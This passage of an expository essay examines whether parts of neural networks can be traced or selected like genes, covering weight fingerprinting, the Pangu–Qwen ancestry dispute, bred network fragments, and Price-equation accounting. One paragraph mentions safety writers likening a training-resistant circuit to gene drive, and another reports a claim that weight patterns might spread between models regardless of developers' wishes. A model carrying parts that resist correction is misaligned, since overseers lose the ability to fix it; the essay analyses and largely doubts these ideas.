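Two other experiments suggest some caution about tracing parts this way. Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 and replaced its feed-forward layers, one at a time, with new ones twice as wide. Each new layer started from random weights and learned to reproduce the old layer's outputs. Their second test still linked each new layer to the corresponding layer of Llama 2. Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained new ones, starting from zeros, for a different vocabulary. After 1.6 billion tokens, the new embeddings did not significantly match the originals, but after 4.8 billion, all 896 positions matched.

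Both teams present these results as signs of robustness, and they are when the goal is to identify a whole model. For tracing the ancestry of a part, they are closer to false positives, because nobody copied that part's weights. The new layer resembled the old one because it had learned to imitate it, and the new embeddings presumably resembled the old ones because they had to work with inherited layers. A match can therefore show that a part belongs to a related model or learned from an earlier part, even if its weights were not copied from an earlier model.

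### Choosing among possible parents

Zhu and colleagues ask whether two models are related at all. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, start with a fine-tuned "child" and a list of candidates, and ask which candidate is the parent. One of their methods predicts what the child's output would be if a given candidate were its parent:

predicted output = f_p(x) + ∇f_p(x) · (θ_c − θ_p)

where f_p is the candidate's function, θ_p and θ_c are the weights of the candidate and the child, and ∇f_p records how the candidate's output responds to small changes in its weights. If the candidate is the real parent, and fine-tuning changed it only a little, the prediction should be close to the child's actual output.

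For example, suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs w²x. A child with a weight of 3.1 outputs 9.61x. Candidates with weights of 3 and −3 both output 9x, so their outputs can't distinguish them. The formula predicts that the child will output 9x + 6x × 0.1 = 9.6x if it came from the first candidate and 9x − 6x × 6.1 = −27.6x if it came from the second. The first prediction is much closer to the child's actual output, which favours the first candidate.

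Real fine-tuning often changes a network too much for this approximation to hold. For simple networks fine-tuned on pictures of clothing, the method based on it identified the parent at most 27 per cent of the time. Yu and Wang's other method, a neural network that learns from known parent-child pairs, was right 98 per cent of the time on the same task. It also traced image classifiers through several rounds of fine-tuning, with 97.8 per cent accuracy for great-grandparents. Higher learning rates and longer fine-tuning made detection harder.

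Researchers tested the trained detector on parts in a single constructed case. They assembled a vision transformer from layers of several others, fine-tuned it, and used the detector to identify each layer's source. It identified all of them correctly. This is encouraging, but the true sources were among the candidates. A method that always picks the most likely candidate will name the wrong parent if the right one is missing.

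### Fingerprints and merged parents

Fingerprinting methods reduce a model's weights to a much smaller summary. Bin Adil and Aamir read 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might be 15 gigabytes, always sampling the same positions in matrices of the same shape. Their tool combines direct comparison of the sampled weights with several statistics, and reports a parent only if the estimated probability is at least 0.9. It found the correct parent for all 13 models in their main test and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. With so few comparisons, the true rate of false matches could be as high as about 3 per cent.

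The same samples can reveal the proportions of a merge. Suppose fine-tuning changed two sampled weights by +0.2 and 0 in one parent, and by 0 and −0.1 in the other. If the merged model differs from the shared base by +0.06 and −0.07, it contains 30 per cent of the first parent's changes and 70 per cent of the second's. Bin Adil and Aamir do this calculation with about half a million sampled weights at a time. They estimated mixing weights of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 for Monarch-7B, whose developer had published values of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30.

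Mixing ratios can also be recovered layer by layer. In another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, the ratio varied with depth and followed opposite curves for attention and feed-forward layers. The recovered ratios had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve for attention and 0.970 for feed-forward layers. So the parentage of an averaged layer can be traced even though it has no single ancestor. The exception was the lowest layer, where the two parents were almost identical and no method could have told their contributions apart. The result also depends on which models are listed as possible ancestors. When the list left out a model's true parent but included a grandparent, the calculation gave the grandparent a share of 0.44.

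Fingerprints can fail in other ways. Reordering or rotating a matrix's weights defeats direct comparison but doesn't change its singular values, which measure the sizes of its main components. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR because it can't compare models with different numbers of layers. They warn that a determined opponent could defeat any of their signals by retraining the model heavily enough.

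Comparing two models' matrices can show how far a part has changed since the models separated, which a yes-or-no answer about ancestry does not. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, measure how much training has turned the main directions of each matrix, concentrating on the directions and layers that changed most. A score of 1 means no change. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on a tenth of a small instruction dataset, 0.889 against one fine-tuned on all of it, and 0.814 against Meta's own instruction-tuned version. When they fine-tuned a mathematics model by three methods, the main directions of the key and value matrices in its attention layers barely turned, while those of the query and feed-forward matrices turned by amounts that depended on the method. Some parts may therefore preserve evidence of their ancestry better than others.

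### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group called the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and then training it further. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), also accuses Huawei of misrepresenting how it developed Pangu.

To fingerprint a model, Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's query, key, value and output attention matrices, which gave four curves per model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The two models' feed-forward layers also had similar statistics. As a check, the group examined a model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled from one of its own dense models, and found that its curves still resembled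 those of the original.

Huawei denied that it had derived Pangu from Qwen, and its technical report describes training on 13 trillion tokens. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the accusers' online repository was later removed, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis while the dispute was in the press. In a comparison of 25 models, Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu's origin as unclear.

The correlation is high enough to need an explanation, but copying is not the only possible one. Each curve contains only one number per layer, and a similar training recipe might produce a similar curve. Chen and colleagues found that this fingerprint's scores for unrelated models overlapped with its scores for different-sized models from one series, which share a recipe but not weights. Within the Qwen family, Yoon and colleagues found correlations from 0.4 to 0.9. But Huawei and Alibaba supposedly developed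 their models separately, so a shared recipe would also be surprising. A match in the order of neurons or the orientation of embeddings would be stronger evidence of copying, because following the same recipe from a different random start doesn't reproduce either.

### Family trees built from descriptions

The largest family trees of models rely on developers' reports rather than on weights. Laufer and colleagues built theirs from the tags that developers on Hugging Face use to say they fine-tuned, merged, compressed or adapted an existing model. Missing or incorrect tags therefore lead to missing or incorrect links in the tree.

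The "DNA" in which they measured resemblance is also descriptive text. Their main method counts the terms in two models' descriptions, emphasizes rare terms, and calculates how similar the two sets of counts are. Because the descriptions don't contain the models' weights, two models could have identical descriptions without sharing any weights, or the same weights with different descriptions.

The comparison covered only fine-tuned models and left out merges, so each model had one parent, as in asexual reproduction. The results therefore cannot show how recombination affects resemblance, even at the level of labels. The researchers suggest that future work could treat merging as a form of sexual reproduction.

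Their finding that siblings are more alike than parent and child is surprising, because random changes to inherited traits would produce the opposite. Two siblings would differ by two sets of changes, and a parent and child by only one. The researchers conclude that the changes tend to go in the same direction. For example, a large company's model might list ten languages and have a long, carefully written description, while two developers who fine-tune it might each list only English and use an automatic template. About 30 per cent of derived models have descriptions that mention automatic generation.

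Biologists would call the extra resemblance between siblings convergence, since the siblings share traits that their parent lacked. Anyone who reconstructed ancestry from these labels alone could easily mistake two models with similar uses for close relatives.

### Distillation leaves little trace in the weights

Distillation is the hardest route to detect. A student that starts from its own random weights shares no neuron order or orientation with its teacher, so Zhu and colleagues count the two as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that no weight-based method can detect distillation.

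However, many students share weights with their teachers, as in most cases of subliminal learning. Zhu and colleagues found a strong match between the first feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, with a result of about 10⁻⁶³. The student's developers therefore probably started it from GPT-2's weights, which would explain some of the attention heads the two models share. But the match is not evidence of the distillation that followed.

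Similar outputs do not prove shared ancestry either. Zhang and Goldstein point out that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions. An ability can therefore pass from one company's models to another's even if no layer has an ancestor that these methods could find.

Some American developers suspect that this has already happened. OpenAI, for example, has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. Distillation itself is a standard technique. Comparing weights would be unlikely to settle such a dispute.

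## Have fragments of networks been bred as units in their own right?

In some experiments, researchers deliberately bred parts of networks in populations of their own, so nobody has to reconstruct the parts' ancestry. The evolved image classifiers are not an example, because whole networks competed even though their layers inherited weights. Neither is M2N2, which scores only whole merged models. The earliest examples come from 1990s work in neuroevolution, which uses evolutionary algorithms to find a network's weights, usually instead of gradient descent.

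### Neurons that earn fitness from their networks

Most neuroevolution treats a complete network as one individual. Moriarty and Miikkulainen's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution* introduced SANE, a method in which the individuals are single neurons. Each neuron is a list of its connection weights. A second population contains "blueprints", each listing the neurons in one network. The computer builds that network, tests it on a task, and credits the score to the blueprint and to every neuron in it. Both populations then reproduce, with higher scorers leaving more offspring.

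A neuron's fitness is its average score over all the networks it joins. Suppose each network has two neurons, and its score is the sum of what they contribute. Neuron A contributes 5 points, B contributes 4, C contributes 2 and D contributes nothing. If the computer first pairs A with D and B with C, the two networks score 5 and 6, so C gets more credit than A despite contributing much less. After every possible pairing, A has averaged 7 points, B about 6.3, C 5 and D about 3.7. This matches the order of their contributions, although D still gets some credit for its partners' work.

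The same rule keeps the population varied. Suppose a second copy of A adds nothing to a network that already has one. If A becomes very common, it is mostly placed in networks with other copies of A and scores 5, while a rare B is mostly placed with A and scores 9. B then spreads until A is less common. A neuron's fitness therefore depends on which other neurons are in the population, as a gene's fitness often depends on other genes.

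Moriarty and Miikkulainen tested SANE on balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart. It found good networks 9 to 16 times faster than one standard learning method, and twice as fast as two others, one of which evolved whole networks.

SANE works badly for recurrent networks, whose neurons send signals to one another over time. A neuron's behaviour in these networks depends heavily on its partners, and SANE may give it quite different partners in every test. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes a successor called Enforced SubPopulations (ESP), which keeps a separate population of neurons for each position in the network. ESP builds a network by picking one neuron at random from each subpopulation, and neurons breed only within their own subpopulation. As the subpopulations specialise, each neuron's partners become more consistent from test to test.

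Neurons in ESP are like alleles, the alternative versions of a gene that compete for one place on a chromosome. A successful neuron can displace its rivals for its own position in the network but can't take over other positions. In SANE, a network can contain several copies of the same neuron.

When researchers used ESP to steer a simulated robot through a maze, the subpopulations took on recognisable jobs. One slowed the robot for obstacles ahead, and others turned it away from obstacles on the left or right. But most subpopulations did at least two of these jobs to some extent. The chapter attributes this overlap to selection. Because the computer assembles networks at random, some contain a poor neuron, and those networks do better if their other neurons can compensate.

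Researchers have tried the same approach, called cooperative coevolution, on both smaller and larger parts. CoSyNE gives each connection its own subpopulation. With so many subpopulations, random combinations rarely worked together, so CoSyNE keeps most combinations intact between generations and shuffles only a few connections. CoDeepNEAT breeds modules of several layers, and produced an image-captioning network that performed 5 per cent better than the human design it started from. Its modules inherit a design, such as the types of layer and how they connect, and gradient descent then trains the weights.

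### Layers that took over a population of robots

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Genes in Intelligent Agents*, bred "learngenes", fragments of a trained network that pass to the next generation while all the other weights start at random values. The agents were simulated four-legged robots that learned to cross obstacle courses by trial and error. Each had two six-layer networks, an "actor" that selected its movements and a "critic" that estimated how promising its situation was.

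Every generation went through the same steps:

1. Each of 50 agents received a fragment from a "gene pool", copied into the matching layers of its network.
2. Each agent trained for 50 attempts on a course with steps, bumps, hills or rubble.
3. The computer sorted the agents at random into tournaments of three. The agent with the highest average reward, adjusted for the difficulty of its course, won.
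4. The computer extracted a fragment from each of the 17 winners. The best of these replaced low-scoring fragments in the pool, and a "gene tree" recorded the parent of each.

In the main experiment, a fragment consisted of any two of the actor's six layers, which allows 15 different pairs. The pool began with seven versions of each pair, 105 fragments in all. A winner could pass on a different pair from the one it had inherited, but the rules favoured continuity. If a pair's share of the pool's total score is p, a winner that inherited this pair passes it on with probability

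1/(2 − p)

which is always at least a half.

After 100 generations, the pair made up of the actor's last two layers had completely replaced the other 14 pairs. When Feng and colleagues bred single layers instead, the last layer was the most successful, but it raised fitness much less than the last two layers did together. Fragments of the critic brought almost no benefit.

Part of this victory may be due to the scoring rule, which divided the host's fitness f by a measure of the fragment's size:

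score = f / (√nᵢ + √nⱼ)

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. The last layer is much smaller than those in the middle, because it connects 48 neurons to only eight outputs. If all hosts were equally fit, the last two layers would score about 1.4 times as high as two middle layers. But the first and last layers together are smaller still, and that pair died out, so size can't be the whole explanation.

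Before any training, agents with the final inherited fragments moved further towards the finish and in a straighter line than agents with entirely random weights, and their penalty for large movements was only 7 per cent as high. Feng and colleagues call this behaviour instinct. It is surprising because the inherited layers receive their input through four layers of random weights. One possible reason it works is that the fragments sat behind new random layers in every generation, which would favour versions that could handle almost any input.

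Agents with the fragments also learned faster. On the four original courses, they reached the same rewards at least 100 attempts sooner than agents that started from scratch. They kept an advantage on four new courses with obstacles their ancestors had never met. On one of these, a course of dunes, they did better before any training than the other agents did at any point in training.

Feng and colleagues also compared the fragments with ordinary pre-training, in which an agent practises on all four kinds of obstacle and passes on every weight. The pre-trained agents started well on the new courses but fell behind later, and on two courses they ended up worse than agents trained from scratch. Feng and colleagues argue that a complete network carries over behaviour specific to the old courses, while a fragment carries only what is useful on all of them. However, each fragment came from up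 to 100 generations of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing on only part of a network.

### The case for Lamarckian inheritance

Feng and colleagues call this evolution Lamarckian because agents pass on what their inherited layers have learned. If this knowledge accumulates, fragments from later generations should help newborn agents more, and they did. Newborn agents with fragments from generation 90 outperformed agents that had started from scratch and were halfway through training. The gene tree also contained some early fragments that performed poorly but had many successful descendants.

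The label fits, but inherited improvements make the role of selection harder to assess. If each agent improves its fragment and passes it to the next, the fragments should get better over time even if the computer chooses the winners at random. The robot experiments don't separate this effect from selection.

### Fragments tested in fresh networks

A later study does separate them. In *Transferring Core Knowledge via Learngenes*, Feng, Wang and Geng (2024) bred fragments of two image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet12. Each layer of such a network applies many small filters to the image, and the next layer's filters take the results as input. A fragment contains some of the filters from each layer and the weights that connect them, so it runs through the whole network, more like a circuit than a layer.

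These fragments also mutate by gaining a randomly chosen filter or losing one, while gradient descent changes their weights. Their structure therefore varies at random, as in standard accounts of evolution, but training directs the changes to their weights.

In each generation, 20 networks inherited fragments and learned to sort pictures into randomly selected categories. The computer extracted a fragment from each network, mutated it, and copied the mutated fragment into a new network whose other weights were random. It then trained the new network on 16 categories reserved for scoring, and the network's accuracy became the fragment's score. Tournaments of three picked seven winners. A family tree recorded descent, and when a fragment won, its ancestors in the pool received part of its score, so fragments with successful descendants got more chances to reproduce.

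Feng and colleagues ran this for 250 generations and tested the resulting fragments on 20 categories not used in training or selection. By the end, the fragments contained about a fifth of a network's weights. VGG11 reached 69.8 per cent accuracy with a fragment from generation 10 and 78.1 per cent with one from generation 250, compared with 67.1 per cent when trained from scratch. The fragments helped most early in training. After 30 updates, VGG11 averaged 47 per cent with a fragment and 16 per cent with standard random weights.

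They then removed parts of the procedure to see which of them mattered:

| How the network started | VGG11 | ResNet12 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely random weights | 67.1% | 65.7% |
| Fragment cut from an ordinary pre-trained network | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| Bred without mutation | 75.0% | 80.8% |
| Bred with winners and parents chosen at random | 76.3% | 80.5% |
| Bred with one network per generation | 76.6% | 81.5% |
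| Bred by the full method | 78.1% | 82.5% |

Feng and colleagues conclude from these results that every part of the procedure helps. Selecting the better fragments, however, added only about two points. The full method improved on random weights by 11.0 points for VGG11 and 16.8 for ResNet12. When winners and parents were chosen at random, the gains were still 9.2 and 14.8. A single line of fragments with no competitors did slightly better than random selection. Most of the full method's remaining gain came from inheritance and repeated learning.

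Feng and colleagues could also transfer the fragments to networks of different sizes and designs. When a network had more layers than the fragment, they added layers that at first passed on the fragment's signals unchanged, much as Net2Net does. A fragment bred in VGG11 raised the accuracy of ResNet18, a different type of network, from 67.6 to 78.2 per cent at recognising bird species. A fragment's descendants can therefore spread to networks that inherit no other weights.

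Some learngenes are taken from a single model rather than bred. In *Learngene* (2023), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a smaller model on the same task as a large "ancestry model", used a third network to find which of the large model's layers most resembled the smaller model's, and copied those layers into new models. The new models inherit these layers, but the layers never competed with rival versions over several generations.

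### Crediting the host or the fragment

A fragment does nothing outside a network, so every method has to evaluate it by the performance of a network that contains it. The methods differ in how well they separate the fragment's contribution from that of the rest of the network.

In the experiments with robots, a new fragment's score depended on the agent that had just trained it. A mediocre fragment could win a tournament because the agent's other layers started with good random weights. The division by size also meant that the fragments that spread were not always the ones that helped their hosts most. Two middle layers had to make their host about 40 per cent fitter than the last two layers did to get the same score.

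SANE and ESP reduce the influence of luck by averaging over many hosts. The image study instead moves the fragment to a new host, so the other weights in the network where it developed can't affect the result. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by how much milk his daughters produce, but they normally wait for many daughters. The image study tests each fragment in one fresh network, whose random weights could still make the fragment look better or worse than it is.

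*Neuroevolution of Collective Systems* describes a more direct measure, called difference evaluation, which compares a network's score with and without a particular neuron. In the earlier example, the network of A and D scores 5 points with or without D, so D's difference is zero. Removing C from a network with A lowers the score from 7 to 5, so C's difference is 2. In experiments on balancing two poles and on exploration by simulated rovers, combining this measure with the network's score produced better solutions more quickly.

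Difference evaluation can make two neurons that do the same job both seem useless, because removing either one alone may not hurt the network's performance. The overlap that made ESP's networks robust would then receive little credit, which is one reason to keep the whole network's score as well.

### Could a brain copy its own circuits?

In all these experiments, a computer program does the copying. The neuronal replicator hypothesis is that a brain might copy parts of its own network, so that natural selection could act on the copies during an animal's life.

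The hypothesis addresses a gap in earlier theories. Gerald Edelman's "neural Darwinism" holds that groups of neurons compete during development and learning, and that the successful ones grow stronger. Francis Crick distinguished this from natural selection because the groups never replicate. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* adds that Edelman's original theory described a single round of variation and selection, while evolution needs many. Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands reviewed such theories in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (2012) and found replicators in only two of them. In one, the replicators are connections between neurons, and in the other they are patterns of activity.

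Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, proposed a way to copy a pattern of connections between neurons. They simulated two layers of neurons, with each neuron in the "parent" layer connected to one in the "offspring" layer. Random signals made the parent neurons fire. If a strong connection ran from parent neuron A to parent neuron B, B tended to fire just after A, and their counterparts in the offspring layer fired in the same order. Connections within the offspring layer grew stronger when one neuron repeatedly fired just before another, as many connections between real neurons do, so the layer gradually developed a matching connection from A's counterpart to B's.

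This simple version copied some patterns perfectly, including a row of 50 neurons with strong connections at regular intervals, but it made systematic errors with other patterns. If neuron A makes B fire and B makes C fire, A also fires before C, so the offspring layer may acquire a direct connection from A to C that the parent layer lacks. Fernando and colleagues added ways to correct such errors, then used the improved mechanism to evolve patterns of connections. But they assumed that each parent neuron already had an exact counterpart in the offspring layer. When they simulated how this pairing might form, some neurons were matched to the wrong position, and others shared a position.

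They give a good reason why copying would be useful. A brain that modifies its only version of a circuit may lose a solution that worked, and modifying a copy avoids this. Gradient descent without checkpoints can lose working solutions in the same way.

Networks could copy activity instead of connections. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2021) models neighbouring networks that compare their output signals. The network with the better signal trains the other to imitate it, much as in distillation. The population consists of signals, and the networks are only the places they occupy. Imperfect imitation produces variation, and over many rounds the signals got better at problems such as finding a short route through a list of cities. But above a certain level of noise, the population lost good solutions faster than selection could preserve them.

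A third version needs no copying. In *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* (Fernando, Vasas and colleagues, 2011), the competing units are routes that activity can take through a single network. Suppose activity takes one route 75 per cent of the time and a better-rewarded route 25 per cent. After one competition, the model multiplies the worse route's connection by 0.9 and the better route's by 1.1, then rescales them to sum to one. The shares become 71 and 29 per cent, and with enough rounds the better route takes over.

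Whether this is natural selection depends on the definition. The biologist John Maynard Smith held that units of evolution have to multiply. George Price required only that a trait be statistically associated with its chance of being passed on. The routes meet Price's definition but not Maynard Smith's, because they become more frequent without ever being copied. Since routes share connections, strengthening one can also strengthen parts of others.

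The main objection to the hypothesis is that nobody has shown a brain copying circuits or activity in this way, as its supporters acknowledge. Fernando and colleagues presented their 2008 model as an exploration without empirical confirmation. *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics*, which is sympathetic to the hypothesis, also notes the lack of experimental verification. In 2021, Czégel and colleagues still wrote about what would follow if neuronal replicators exist. The models make it plausible that known kinds of learning could copy a circuit, but not that any brain uses them to do so.

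### Breeding compared with ordinary training

The bred fragments of image classifiers pass all four tests for a part. The family tree records their descent, and each fragment starts with its parent's weights. Different versions pass on their differences, and a fragment can leave many copies while the rest of its original network leaves none. The fragments also show that parts of networks can be units of selection, although the selection was weak. Fragments that scored well in a fresh network left more descendants, and breeding from them gave better results than breeding at random.

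But the researchers had to build all of that process themselves, because ordinary training includes none of its steps. They kept rival versions of a part side by side, placed them in new hosts, scored them and copied them according to their scores.

Like the path model, gradient descent strengthens connections that help and weakens those that don't, which under Price's definition is the best argument that ordinary training selects among parts. But gradient descent doesn't try rival routes and compare their rewards, as the path model does, and even if its updates count as selection, they don't change how many copies of a part exist. A developer who wanted layers to evolve would have to add copying that depends on how useful each layer is, as Dwivedi and colleagues did for one round when they made extra copies of the most valuable experts.

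## Can a part spread independently of the models that carry it?

The researchers who bred neurons and learngenes set out to create populations of parts. Most developers only copy, fine-tune and sometimes merge whole models, so any selection among parts would be a side effect. Writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI disagree about whether such selection could happen. Some think selection acts on whole models, while others think it favours patterns of weights and that models only carry them.

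### Whole models as the units of selection

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, explicitly argues that the evolutionary units are whole trained models and their lineages. He treats gradient descent as a kind of development, like an animal's growth before it reproduces. Models evolve by natural selection, on this account, if they inherit a lot from their parents, they vary, developers reuse successful models more often, and success depends on the performance of the whole model. The last condition makes the model the unit. It is an assumption about how developers choose, and it would fail wherever they compared layers and reused the best ones separately.

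By Dalla Riva's definition, models can inherit a design, dataset or training recipe as well as weights. In one experiment, a population of small language models evolved for 25 generations. Each model had a heritable setting between 0 and 1 that controlled how much of its training code contained brackets. Selection favoured models that predicted correct code better than the same code with its brackets scrambled, and the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89. Because the setting that spread was a training recipe, a line of models in Dalla Riva's sense could continue even if every layer of each new model started from random weights.

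Dalla Riva also describes "horizontal transfer", in which attention or mixtures of experts spread from one laboratory to another. These are designs, and a laboratory that adopts one after reading about it receives none of another laboratory's trained weights. A design can therefore spread far beyond the models that first used it without giving any trained layer new descendants.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare Darwinian and Lamarckian evolution mathematically, and they too treat the system that inherits as a whole. Each lineage in their model passes on a single number, the probability of choosing one of two actions, which they equate with an AI system's inherited "model or agent configurations". Lineages never combine, and no part of a configuration is passed on separately. The model therefore can't show whether a part could spread by itself, although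 it addresses how much selection matters when systems also learn.

Dalla Riva's conclusions depend on conditions that the paper describes as more plausible for laboratory populations of small models than for commercial ones. So even selection among whole models may be weaker in practice than the theory allows.

### Models as vehicles

Turtel takes the opposite view in *Darwin's LLMs*. He argues that the replicators are "specific traits and patterns of weights" that make a model more likely to be copied, and that the model is their vehicle, as an organism is the vehicle of its genes. He expects traits that increase their own transmission to become more common, whether or not anyone wants them to. He adds that subliminal learning might let a trait pass between models through training data, much faster than developers could copy the models.

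His evidence for selection, however, concerns whole models. Developers choose models for their size, speed and benchmark scores, and the most popular ones on Hugging Face have millions of downloads while the least popular have none. This shows that some models leave more copies than others, but not that any pattern of weights has left more copies than the rest of the model containing it.

Traits must also be considered separately from patterns of weights, because a student can acquire its teacher's preference without receiving any of the teacher's layers. If a trait did spread through text on the internet, there would be a stronger case for calling it independent than for any layer, because it could reach models that were made without using its first host. But in most experiments, subliminal learning worked only when teacher and student had closely related starting weights, so the trait would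 spread mainly among related models. It would also have to make its hosts produce more text than other models do, or text that transmits the trait more effectively. Turtel gives no example of such a trait.

### Coalitions of replicators

A third position, which the blogger charlesr-w calls "coalitional Darwinism" in *Fruit of Preterition*, explains how many small replicators can become one large unit. Suppose several kinds of replicator share a compartment. They all do better if they cooperate, but each could gain by cheating. Compartments will prosper if they evolve ways to exclude outsiders, punish cheats and suppress competition among their members. If the members can eventually reproduce only together, selection acts on the compartment, and its members become something like its genome.

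Cheating can survive even then. Let a member gain an advantage s over other members by doing damage of rs to its host. Selection among members can favour the cheat only if s is large enough to stand out from chance, and selection among hosts can remove it only if rs is large enough to stand out too. The cheat can therefore persist when

1/N_members ≤ s ≤ 1/(r N_hosts)

where the N's are the sizes of the two populations. With 10,000 members, 100 hosts and an r of 0.5, this covers any advantage from 0.01 to 2 per cent. The range is wide because selection detects small differences better in large populations, and there are usually more members than hosts.

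The blogger wants the theory to apply to circuits in language models but leaves the mathematics of neural networks to later posts. The theory is hard to apply to these circuits because its inequality requires a gain s that the member gets apart from its host. When a developer copies a checkpoint, every part of the model gets exactly one new copy, so no part can spread faster than the others. Coalitions in biology form when replicators that once reproduced separately begin to reproduce together. The parts of a network are copied together from the start, and only practices such as merging models and reusing single layers allow them to be copied separately.

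### Meiotic drive and circuits that resist training

The biological case closest to a cheating part is meiotic drive. Most animals have two versions of each gene, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives each version an equal chance of being passed on, but a driving gene is passed to more than half of the offspring. The best-known example is the t haplotype of mice, a long stretch of chromosome containing many genes. In a male with one t haplotype and one normal version, the t haplotype impairs the sperm that lack it, so more than 90 per cent of his offspring may inherit it. The t haplotype persists in wild populations even though males with two copies are sterile.

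Gene drive is a contest between two versions of a gene in one animal. Some writers on AI safety have compared it with a circuit that gradient descent can't easily change, perhaps because any small change to the circuit would raise the loss. But such a circuit gets no extra copies by staying unchanged, and it normally has no rival to displace, because a network usually has only one version of each part.

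Recombination limits conflict among genes by giving each one new partners in every generation, and drive bypasses that limit. Gradient descent also lacks recombination, so a network trained only by gradient descent has no such limit to bypass.

Merging might let a part spread independently, because it combines two versions of the part and determines how much of each the new model contains. A part that tends to make up most of the merged version would be the counterpart of a driving gene. How much this matters depends on how often developers merge models. Kruijssen (2026), who mutates and selects whole models in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, considers recombination less suitable for AI because models don't typically produce offspring by combining parameters, though he notes exceptions. Laufer and colleagues likewise found that merges were "considerably more rare" on Hugging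 Face than other ways of deriving a model.

### Separating selection from change in transmission

In 1970, George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from other kinds of change. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in a form that also covers learning algorithms. If z is any measurable property of a part, then

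Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The left-hand side is the change in average z from one generation to the next. A part's relative fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if parts with a high z leave more copies than others, so it measures selection. Δz is how much a part's copies differ from the part, and E(w Δz) averages this difference over all the copies, so it measures change during transmission.

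Suppose half the layers in a population have a z of 2 and half have a z of 4. Each layer with a z of 2 leaves one copy, and each with a z of 4 leaves three. The average is two copies, so w is 0.5 for the first group and 1.5 for the second, and the selection term is 0.5. Developers then fine-tune all the copies, which raises every z by 3, so the transmission term is 3. The average z rises from 3 to 6.5, and selection accounts for only a seventh of the increase.

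Further training can also cancel the effect of selection. If fine-tuning instead brings every copy to a z of 6, the selection term is still 0.5 and the transmission term is 2.5. But the average would have reached 6 even if all the layers had left the same number of copies. Selection may therefore make no lasting difference even when the covariance is large.

Frank describes gradient descent and natural selection with a single law. In a population, selection moves the average of a property by an amount that depends on how much the members vary and how steeply fitness rises with the property. As the population narrows to a single set of weights, that slope becomes a gradient. Dalla Riva keeps gradient descent out of the Price equation. The two views are compatible, since Frank compares the form of the updates and Dalla Riva asks which things leave copies. We need Dalla Riva's approach to count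 parts. While a single layer trains, it has no rival copies, so its fitness w can't vary, the covariance is zero, and every change that training makes to the layer belongs to the transmission term.

Lo and Zhao's results suggest how large the transmission term can be. In their main example, the environment changes so that only one individual in 10,000 has the best behaviour. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to remove 99 per cent of the loss of growth. If the other individuals can learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, it takes 22 generations. If they also try out a random improvement in each generation before learning, it takes 6.2 generations. Learning makes the lineages more alike, so selection has fewer differences to act on.

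Selection still matters when learning optimises for the wrong target. In another version of the model, a faulty evaluation leads the learners to behave in ways that don't best suit their environment. They never catch up with the well-adapted lineage, which selection slowly favours. Something similar could be true of parts, because training evens out differences that affect the loss but not necessarily those that don't, such as how well a layer survives merging. If selection on parts has a lasting effect, it is probably on properties of this kind.

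### When developers copy whole models

If developers only ever copy whole models, a part becomes more or less common only as the model carrying it does. For example, two models of the same design might differ in all 32 feed-forward layers, although only the difference in layer 20 affects how well they work. Developers make three derivatives of the better model for every one of the other. If the two models started out equally common and only the derivatives are counted, the share of models carrying each of the better model's 32 layers rises from 50 to 75 per cent. These layers include some that do nothing useful, and could include some that are slightly harmful.

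Biologists call it hitchhiking when a gene variant becomes more common because organisms inherit it together with another variant that selection favours. In species that reproduce sexually, recombination separates variants over generations, so usually only those close together on the same chromosome can hitchhike for long. Asexual organisms pass on their whole genome together, just as copying a checkpoint copies all its layers.

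The Price equation alone can't detect hitchhiking. The covariance is equally large for all 32 layers because it depends only on how many copies each layer left, not on why. To find the cause, an engineer could put both versions of each layer into the same host and compare the results. The engineer could also test each version in many hosts, which is roughly what recombination does for genes.

Layer 20 made the difference, but it gained no more copies than the 31 layers that came with it. A follower of Dawkins might say that selection favoured layer 20, which is a fair account of the cause, but a theory of whole models would have predicted the same result. The two theories make different predictions only if a part can gain more copies than the rest of its host.

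### When merging favours one version

Merging could let a part spread independently of the models that carry it. In an imaginary population, half the models carry version A of a layer and half carry version B. In every generation, the models pair at random and merged models replace them, each taking the whole layer from one parent. When the parents carry different versions, the merging method keeps A with a probability of 0.7, regardless of how well the merged model performs.

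| Generation | Models with A | Pairs in which both have A | Mixed pairs | Models with A in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25 + 0.7 × 50 = 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 36% | 48% | 36 + 0.7 × 48 = 69.6% |
| 2 | 69.6% | 48.4% | 42.3% | 48.4 + 0.7 × 42.3 = 78.1% |

In general, if p is the share of models with A and k is the probability that a mixed pair passes it on, the share in the next generation is

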